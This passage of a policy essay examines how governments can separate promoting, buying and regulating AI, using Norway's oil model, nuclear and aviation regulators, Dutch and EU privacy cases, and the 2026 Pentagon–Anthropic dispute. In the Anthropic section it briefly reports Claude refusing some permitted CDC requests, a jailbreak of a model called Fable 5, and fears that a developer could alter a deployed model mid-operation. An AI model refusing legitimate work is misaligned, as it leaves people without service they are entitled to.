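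Passive ownership doesn't change the financial interest. In the worked example, the fund still loses $1.7 billion, whoever manages it. Diversification would shrink the loss. If the fund sold most of its OpenAI shares and bought a broad mixture of assets, until OpenAI made up 1 per cent of its $42.6 billion, the same delay would cost it about $17 million. Norway's oil fund goes further and invests only abroad, so it owns no shares in companies listed at home. An American fund that received AI shares as a gift could sell them gradually and reach much the same position. The ban on sales in Sanders's bill would prevent this, and the fund's value would continue to depend on the companies its commissioners were supposed to restrain.

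#### The income is walled off

A rule for AI shares like Norway's rule for oil income would keep Commerce from paying for its testing centre or chip programmes out of Intel's gains. Drawing a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over several years, as Alaska does, would also reduce the effect of any one decision on payments. If the fund's value were 4 per cent lower in just one year of a five-year average, a $1,000 payment would drop by $8.

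Separating the government's shareholding from its regulators can't stop a minister from taking pride in a rising share price. If the returns go straight to households, the interest in high share prices passes from the government to voters. Alaskans strongly defend the annual dividend they receive from the state's oil fund. When Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half in 2016, a state senator sued and lost. A politician who wanted to delay a profitable AI model might face similar anger from a whole country.

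## Governments as users and buyers of AI

A government that owns no shares in AI companies may still be one of the industry's biggest customers. Tax offices use AI to pick out suspicious claims, and armed forces use it to analyse intelligence. Because the state uses AI, it has to enforce its AI rules against its own offices. It may also be tempted to use its regulatory or security powers to win a dispute with a company it buys AI from.

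### Regulating other public bodies

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental standards. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. It also covered 4,277 water utilities, 89 per cent of them public, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The statistical models controlled for each facility's size, past violations and state, and for the income and make-up of the surrounding county.

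| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | About 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent air pollution breaches | About 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or wrongly treated drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Failing to test water or report on it properly | 29% more violations |
| Receiving a fine for an air pollution breach | About 20% less likely |
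| Receiving formal punishment for a water violation | 3% less likely, which could be chance |

The differences in compliance are modest. About one plant or hospital in nine broke the air rules in a given year, so a 9 per cent increase adds about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the gap could have been due to chance. Governments may also own the facilities that are hardest to run, such as hospitals in places that private firms avoid, and the models can only partly adjust for this. Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

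Fines are less effective against public bodies than against companies. A company that breaks the rules can lose customers and investors as well as having to pay the fine, while a public water utility usually has no competitor. Its managers must persuade politicians to pay for better equipment, which can be harder than raising prices. The public that the regulator is supposed to protect also ends up paying the fine. Nor can the regulator credibly threaten to close a public body. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

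Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress. Regulators have less reason to start disputes they expect to lose, and some may be lenient with fellow public servants.

Konisky and Teodoro did not study AI, and they mention privacy only as an area for further research. An AI regulator may be able to avoid the problem because public offices buy much of their AI. If a system is faulty, the regulator could act against the private company that supplied it, and a fine would hurt that company.

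### Supervisors who acted against the state

The Dutch tax administration checked childcare benefit claims partly by looking at whether applicants had a second nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which ministers cannot instruct, found this unlawful and fined the minister of finance €2.75 million in December 2021. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the administration should have deleted the data on dual nationality by January 2014. The administration had also used nationality to look for organised fraud and in a system that automatically scored applications for risk.

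The Dutch data protection authority normally limited fines to €1 million per breach, but it set that limit aside because the case was so serious, as Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* explains. The state secretary responsible, Alexandra van Huffelen, called the fine "very painful" and did not contest it, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *NL* (2021).

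In April 2022 the authority fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the list broke privacy law in six ways. It contained 270,000 people, many wrongly labelled, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The fine came to less than €14 per person on the list, and one part of the state paid it to another.

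These fines also came late. Journalists and members of parliament had already exposed the benefits scandal, and the Dutch government had resigned over it in January 2021, 11 months before the first fine. The authority documented what the tax office had done, but political pressure had already forced the main consequences.

In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had broken data protection law in its use of Microsoft 365, a package of office software. The Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and why, and data leaving Europe lacked adequate safeguards. Instead of imposing a fine, the supervisor ordered the Commission to stop sending data to countries without equivalent protection by 9 December 2024.

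The Commission challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, but also tightened its contract and technical controls. In July 2025 the supervisor found that the Commission now complied and closed the case, about four years after opening it. An order to stop can worry a public office more than a fine, because the office depends on its software. Such an order can also strengthen the office's position in negotiations with its supplier.

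### What the EU's AI Act requires of public bodies

The AI Act applies to public offices as well as companies, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever owns or uses it. If an army lends an image-recognition system to police looking for a suspect, the Act covers the police's use of it.

The EU AI Act classifies many typical government uses as high-risk, including deciding on benefits claims and assessing asylum applications. Public offices must assess how such a system could affect people's rights before they use it, and must register the use in an EU database. Amendments in 2026 postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. For older systems, the Act is stricter with the state than with companies. Companies can keep using them without complying unless the design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities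 must comply by August 2030.

The EU AI Act requires national supervisors to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not say that they must be outside a ministry. Norway's coordinating supervisor and the agency promoting AI answer to the same minister, which is therefore not obviously a breach. The requirements are tighter for AI in policing, border control and justice, where the supervisor must be the data protection authority or another body with comparable independence.

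Each member state decides how far supervisors may fine its own public bodies under the Act. Data protection law gives member states the same choice. The Netherlands allows such fines, and its regulator has fined the tax administration, but Germany exempts its public authorities.

The AI Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for overseeing AI in the EU's own institutions, so the Commission's AI Office does not oversee the Commission's own use. The supervisor can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned use of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches. A large company faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned use.

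### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys from AI companies and can also exclude them from military supply chains as security risks. In 2026 it used that power against Anthropic after a contract dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the events.

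#### The contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Department of Defense gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for the analysis of foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

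In autumn 2025 the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing laws. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department objected mainly that a private company should not have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its usage limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond those limits.

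#### The ultimatum

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts. When he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on use. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

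Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only buy elsewhere. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

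The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

#### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems when an adversary might sabotage them. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in California, along with the orders of 27 February. It contested the department's use of the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026).

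The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

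#### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that the designation went beyond the 2010 law, which Congress had written to guard against saboteurs. The department remained free to buy AI from another company.

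The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, in which it warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new model first. The government did not dispute this evidence, but then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. That would be harder to rule out, but the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so only its distrust of Anthropic distinguished the company from other suppliers.

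The government gave some reasons for that distrust. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. This happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Lawfare criticized the designation but accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier.

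The government's other conduct makes the alleged danger harder to believe. Lin cited reports that the National Security Agency, part of the defence department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

Lin's most important finding for the separation of functions is that Michael wrote the memorandum assessing the company's risk while he was still negotiating its contract. The department's rules require the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in buying Claude, to make that assessment. Michael said that a reorganisation in 2025 had given his office the task, but the rules had not changed. His position was similar to Statoil's when it advised Norway's ministry on development plans in which it had a stake.

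#### The appeal ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in continued use of Claude, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. They considered it the defence secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

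The hearing in May showed what persuaded the majority. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas said the model remained unpredictable even without the fear of a remote off-switch. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box".

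Unpredictability is a good reason to test any AI model, but the models of Anthropic's competitors are unpredictable too, so the government's case against Anthropic specifically depends on trust. A military customer can reasonably worry that a supplier with two conditions today will add more next year, but the same reasoning would let the department blacklist any company that bargains hard. At the hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". She later dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

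| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 defence procurement law | 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Other measures challenged | Trump's ban across all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government appeal expected, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

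On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

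The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Unless a court intervenes, the department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

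### Would an independent regulator have helped?

Independence mattered in the Dutch and European cases. An inspector who worked for the finance minister would have had to recommend fining that minister. The Dutch authority and the European supervisor could act without permission, although both took years to do so.

An AI regulator would probably have had no authority over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The EU's AI Act excludes military use, and the United States has no general AI regulator. The testing scheme in Trump's June order depends on the director of the National Security Agency, who works for the department that blacklisted Anthropic.

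Even a regulator with authority over military AI could not reasonably have forced the department to buy Claude. But it could have set public rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so that a company did not have to write its own into a contract. The department might then have had less reason to complain about a private veto, although it might also have resisted the rules.

An independent body could also have assessed the risk instead of Michael. It would have had to determine whether Anthropic could alter an installed model, a technical question on which the company's evidence went unchallenged in California. But the department's own rules already barred the officials who buy technology from making this assessment. Hegseth accepted Michael's memorandum anyway, and the rule had an effect only because a judge was willing to enforce it.

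Formal independence gives a regulator limited protection against a president. The day after Trump's order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as an independent regulator, refused a request to use Claude, saying that its use was "strictly prohibited". The decision concerned only the commission's own software, so it is weak evidence of how the commission regulates reactors. But it shows how quickly such a body may comply when the president starts a dispute with a supplier.

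Independent bodies can sometimes supervise national security work. In Britain, judges who work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve ministers' warrants for the most intrusive surveillance before the warrants take effect, except in urgent cases. A similar body could check whether an intelligence agency was using AI to watch people unlawfully, which was one of Anthropic's two worries. But it would not control which companies the defence department blacklists, so Anthropic would still have had to go to court.

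## Where the oil comparison fails

In Norway an oil company needs the state's permission before it drills its first well, because the state owns the oil. In most countries a company can train a frontier AI model without asking anyone. Oil and AI differ in other ways too. Some differences give a government more reason to keep its policy, regulatory and commercial roles apart, while others mainly rule out Norway's way of separating them.

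| | Oil in Norway | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state owns the oil and can refuse a licence | Private companies own the models | Leaves it alone, but removes Norway's main tool |
| Mobility | Fields stay where they are | Models, staff and computing can move | Strengthens it, but limits what any regulator can do |
| Hazards | Physical, and officials count them | Disputed, and testers need the developer's help | Strengthens it |
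| Expertise | One state company to restrain | Several private firms that know more than officials | Weakens it |
| Pace | Rules matured over decades | Models change within months | Weakens it |
| Security | Pulls control towards one ministry | Pulls control towards security agencies | Weakens it in both |

### Ownership and mobility

Norway uses its ownership of the oil at every stage, from opening an area of sea to approving the plan for a field. No AI regulator has that kind of control, and the Commerce Department had to rely on contested export powers to restrict Fable 5. Rearranging public bodies would not give a government Norway's control over who takes part, because it would first need a law that lets someone refuse permission.

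Ownership also gives Norway a much larger financial interest in production. Its tax on extra oil profit is almost four times the American corporate rate, and it owns shares in many fields. A government that only taxes AI companies therefore has a weaker revenue motive for leniency. It can also decline to buy shares in them, while a state that owns oil has a financial interest in it regardless. But governments also want AI for economic growth and military strength, whether or not they own shares in AI companies.

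Norway can charge such high taxes partly because a company that leaves must leave the oil behind. An AI developer can copy a model to another country within hours, rent computing power there and move its researchers. Data centres are harder to move, and governments of large markets can still set conditions for selling to their citizens. But a minister who fears losing developers has a reason to ask the regulator to go easy on them, which strengthens the case for a regulator that doesn't answer to that minister. The regulator's independence would not help much with a model that a company trains and runs abroad.

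### Hazards and expertise

Norwegian officials count gas leaks and valve failures, yet nobody can prove that splitting the directorate made the shelf safer. In AI, people disagree even about what counts as a danger. The Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was dangerous, and no record of past accidents could settle the argument. When the evidence leaves so much to judgement, an official's other interests can more easily influence the answer.

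Norway's inspectors can board an oil platform without the operator's permission, but most AI evaluators depend on the developer's consent, which may be harder to get if they work alongside an enforcer. This is a reason to separate testing from enforcement within the regulatory role, although somebody with legal power still has to act on what the evaluators find.

The leading AI developers are private, so in most countries there is no state company to separate from the regulator. The developers also know far more about their models than officials do. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, warns against assuming that a government will handle AI risks better than the companies, because it may lack technical knowledge, gather information badly and react too slowly. Anyone who proposes licences or audits has to show that officials would improve on what companies already do.

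By the same reasoning, a separate regulator should be compared with the combined agency it would replace, given the same limited supply of experts. Poorer oil producers found that dividing a few experts among three bodies can leave all three weak. Zhang is less convincing about the alternative, self-regulation, which Zhang says works especially well when users can see the improvement and want it. Users notice when a chatbot gets a date wrong, but they can't see whether it would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

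Having several rival companies does let officials check one company's account against another's, an advantage Norway lost when Statoil and Norsk Hydro merged their oil businesses. Amazon, for example, reported the weakness in Fable 5.

### Pace and security

Norway spent about thirty years adjusting Statoil's relationship with the state, whereas Anthropic trained a new safeguard for Fable 5 and got the export controls lifted in 18 days. Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, argue that AI standards have to change as quickly as the technology. Consultation between separate agencies is a bigger drawback when conditions change this often, because a model may be out of date before they agree. Carrigan's point that a combined agency can move its staff at once also matters more. But a single department can make mistakes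 quickly too, with nobody outside it to object. No other department had reviewed the Commerce letter to Anthropic.

Security affects both industries in much the same way. Security concerns were behind both Norway's 2023 transfer of responsibility for offshore safety and the National Security Agency's role in American AI testing. Threats make governments want a single chain of command. They also increase secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to see whether one aim is crowding out another.

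### The Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely than oil does. Wu and Liu, who discuss it as a model for an international AI agency, object that nuclear regulators oversee only about 440 power reactors and apply strict, settled standards, whereas AI is widespread and changes fast. This contrast is fair for AI as a whole and for nuclear power today, but weaker for frontier AI, which only a few companies develop, and for the nuclear industry of the 1950s, which had no settled standards.

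Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to manage a government monopoly, with weapons as its first concern. A 1954 law opened the technology to private companies, and the commission then had to build weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Officials were in a hurry because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, and one commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by two historians at the present regulator, describes these events.

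The commission did research for the industry in its own laboratories, subsidised companies' research and offered to lend them fuel free for seven years. Its regulatory staff had almost no experience of commercial reactors. Companies proposed several untried designs, so officials judged each application separately and let construction begin before resolving every safety question. The chairman of its panel of outside safety experts told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Commissioners also worried about being too strict. One of them, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

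In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, about 30 miles from Detroit. Outside experts found too little information to conclude that it could run safely. According to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had agreed to attend the groundbreaking ceremony before the safety review was complete. The commission granted the permit. After the reactor reached full power, a cooling problem melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

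The dispute over emergency cooling was more serious. In 1967 a task force reported that if a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency supply failed, the containment building might not hold the radiation in. Preventing a release therefore depended on an emergency cooling system that nobody had tested properly. The commission planned a test reactor in Idaho, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to develop fast breeder reactors, despite complaints from its regulatory staff and outside experts.

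Preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971 went badly. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break that had caused the leak. The simulated core was only 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result proved little about real plants. But the commission tried to keep the result quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work. Electricity companies were pressing for faster licences, and the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder.

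This is better evidence of goal conflict than the record of the American offshore regulator, because Congress set that regulator's budgets, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission moved the money itself. The Commission had separated its regulators from its developers in 1961 and put the regulators on a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners still controlled both budgets. Walker and Wellock add that the regulatory staff still imposed many requirements that the industry opposed.

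### The split of 1974

Critics of nuclear power said that letting the commission regulate the industry was like letting a fox guard the henhouse. The industry complained about delays. The average wait for a construction permit grew from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, as licence and inspection cases increased sixfold while the staff grew by only half. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. Supporters of the split therefore included both people who wanted stricter regulation and people who wanted faster approvals.

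President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. The two successor agencies began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over development.

Walker and Wellock consider the NRC's final say on safety an improvement, because officials responsible for developing reactors could no longer easily overrule it. But the NRC continued the work the old regulatory staff had done for two decades. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted, though very little radiation escaped.

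The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that October. It found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, four years after the split had removed the regulator's duty to promote nuclear power, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. Inspectors often made no independent checks, and the NRC seldom used its limited power to impose fines. One serving commissioner said the NRC was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

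The accident changed the NRC's behaviour more visibly than the split had. The agency stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and tightened operator training. Longstreth and colleagues report that it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group critical of the industry, argued in an extract published in The Scientist as *The NRC Puts Safety Second* (1987) that the NRC's first loyalty was still to the companies.

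Plant owners thought the opposite. In a study that several of them commissioned in 1994, 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution by the NRC for refusing its requests. The owners had an interest in that finding, and in 1997 Congress's auditors criticised the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its rules on measured risk and results. The NRC suspended its oversight programme and introduced a new one in 2000, which both the industry and a former safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised. Companies seldom need Congress to restrain a regulator they have captured, so the industry's complaints are modest evidence that the split eventually worked. Domenici's threat also shows that Congress can put pressure on a separate agency by threatening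 to cut the agency's budget.

### Going round the regulator

Congress and the president have since weakened the 1974 separation without repealing it. In 2024 Congress required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Under the new statement, from January 2025, the NRC protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. That May, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and ordered it to revise its regulations within 18 months. He also dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

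Another of Trump's orders let the Energy Department authorise private test reactors without an NRC licence. It required the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to approve at least three, with the aim of having them running by 4 July 2026. Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (2025) describes a meeting where a department lawyer promised companies that the government would no longer be "a barrier". One reason for the hurry is that technology companies want nuclear power for their AI data centres.

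The companies the department chose included Oklo, whose reactor design the NRC had rejected in 2022 because the application left significant gaps in its information about possible accidents. Wright had been on Oklo's board until he became energy secretary. Oklo says it won its place through open competition and has continued its safety analysis since 2022, and nothing in the record shows Wright favoured it. But Oklo took a rejected design to a department that wanted reactors built quickly and was led by a former Oklo director.

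The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* announced in the summer of 2026 that Oklo had become the fifth company to start a chain reaction under the scheme. Supporters point out that the department's laboratories have run experimental reactors for decades and that smaller reactors limit how severe an accident can be. The NRC lent the scheme a dozen staff. The five successful starts show that the department can move quickly, but they provide little evidence about the risk of a rare accident.

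A company that wants to sell electricity still needs the NRC's approval. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”* (July 2025) cited press reports that a White House cost-cutting official had told the NRC's leaders to expect to approve any project the Energy or Defense departments had cleared. The eventual rule is less drastic. Applicants may use test data from those departments but must identify differences in design or site that could affect safety, and the NRC still makes its own evaluation (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). In June the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy while arguing that rising demand for power requires quicker licensing (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026).

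Longstreth and colleagues, who favour more nuclear power, warn that the industry could lose the public's trust if restructuring goes too far. The Energy Department's scheme shows how a government can keep a separate regulator but move some of the regulator's work to a department that promotes the technology.

### Japan after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan regulated nuclear safety through an agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. People often pointed out the conflict. Nuclear Engineering International's *Towards enhanced nuclear safety in Japan* reports that reviewers from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency found in 2007 that the regulator was effectively independent, though they thought the law could make this clearer.

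On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. World Nuclear News' *Regulatory shake-up in Japan* lists the main complaints against the regulator. It had not required plants to prepare for a tsunami of that size, and critics accused it of encouraging companies to influence public debates about nuclear power. Poor judgement could explain the lack of tsunami requirements, and a separate agency could make the same mistake. It would be much harder to explain why a regulator would encourage companies to influence public debates if its ministry had not also been promoting nuclear power.

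Japan's industry minister, Banri Kaieda, called it "extremely regrettable" that the country had not separated the regulator earlier, Eco-Business' *Japan’s nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done* reported. That August the cabinet adopted "the separation of nuclear regulation and promotion" as a principle, according to slides from the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which was created as a result. The authority began work in September 2012, attached to the environment ministry. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries* (2024) notes that its founding law stresses the independent use of its powers, and its head can appoint and dismiss officials without asking a minister.

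Evidence of its effect is encouraging. Japan's reactors all shut down after the accident, and each needed the new authority's approval to restart. *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020) concludes that the authority took a robust approach to these decisions, although many had doubted that it would. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

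A regulator inside the industry ministry might also have become stricter after such a disaster. Japan rewrote its safety standards at the same time as it moved the regulator, as Britain did with its offshore rules after Piper Alpha, so the effect of the move is hard to isolate. The 2007 review is still a reason not to judge independence by inspection, since its experts found the regulator independent in practice four years before the accident.

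### A change of wording in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates air safety, and a 1958 law also required it to promote the industry. Congress changed this dual mandate in the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, within five months of the crash of ValuJet Flight 592, which killed 110 people in Florida in May 1996. FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* traces the change to the criticism that followed the crash.

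The change was small. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress replaced "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" with "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology". It also added an item at the top of the list of aims, which made safety and security the highest priorities. A neighbouring section, *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*, still required the FAA in late 2025 to encourage the industry's development. The FAA therefore kept most of its duty to promote aviation, and no staff or budgets moved to another agency.

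It is hard to find evidence that the new wording changed the FAA's work, though a clear order of priorities could still help an official who has to choose between safety and growth, as Carrigan's model suggests. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft. It had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, partly because they knew the aircraft better than its own staff did. A separate agency with the same shortage of experts might also have relied on them.

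### What survives the comparison

The argument about conflicting aims does not depend on oil. The Atomic Energy Commission had no oil revenue to protect, yet it cut safety research to pay for a reactor it wanted. The Commission's motives were to get ahead of foreign rivals and see a new industry succeed, which are closer to the motives of governments that promote AI than Norway's interest in revenue is.

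Norway's specific remedies depend much more on its circumstances. Licensing rounds require the state to own the resource, and moving shares to a different ministry helps only if the government owns shares in the companies. A fund that keeps the income away from ministries would do little about a minister who mainly wants to beat China at AI.

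## Ways to separate the roles in AI

A government that wants one part of the state to restrain another can choose how separate to make them. Norway at first put its oil regulator and Statoil under the same minister, while the Dutch privacy authority does not take orders from any minister. Applied to AI, these arrangements differ mainly in who decides what to do when promoting the technology conflicts with making it safe.

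| Arrangement | Who settles a clash between promotion and safety | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Walls inside one agency | The agency's head | Units of the EU's AI Office |
| Separate agency, same minister | The minister | Norway's two AI agencies |
| Different minister | The cabinet or its leader | Norwegian offshore safety, 1979–2023 |
| Statutory body with its own funding and fixed terms | The legislature, by changing the law | Many central banks |
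| Outside evaluator or auditor | Whoever acts on its report | The non-profit METR, which assesses Anthropic |

### Five degrees of separation

#### Walls inside one agency

An agency's head can quickly separate its testers from the staff who promote the industry, without a new law, by giving the testers their own chief and budget. The testers also need the right to send findings straight to the enforcer without clearing them with those staff.

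In *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments organise regulators, Carrigan and Poole (2015) point out that distance between offices, differences in professional background and separate working systems can reinforce or undermine a formal division. Distance kept the American offshore agency's accountants and inspectors apart. But people who test AI models and people who promote them may well share a building and a background in machine learning, so keeping them separate would depend more on formal rules.

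A wall between roles within one agency costs little, but it blocks some useful information. It also does not restrain the agency's head, as the US Atomic Energy Commission's cuts to safety research showed.

#### A separate agency under the same minister

A safety agency with its own director can object in its own name. But the government pays for a second set of managers, lawyers and computer systems, which was the Interior Department's main complaint about its two offshore bureaus. Specialists also can't move between jobs as easily when conditions change.

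There is little evidence of a benefit, since Norway's 2004 split had no known failure to correct. For AI, this arrangement would help if the pressure to release a model came from an ambitious head of the promotion agency. It would help much less if the pressure came from the minister, who could settle the matter in private.

#### A different minister

If the two agencies answer to different ministers, one minister has a duty to raise safety objections in cabinet. However, decisions take longer, and that minister may have less influence than the one responsible for economic growth.

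Since Japan's nuclear regulator left the industry ministry, it has refused to let a reactor restart, but Norway's failures at the Goliat oil field happened while different ministers were responsible for oil and offshore safety. Putting a regulator under a different minister removes one motive for leniency, though it doesn't give the regulator the skill or persistence to check a company's claims.

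Almost every ministry buys AI, which adds a difficulty. A government looking for a minister with no stake in the technology might have to settle for one with a small stake, such as a justice or consumer minister.

#### A statutory body

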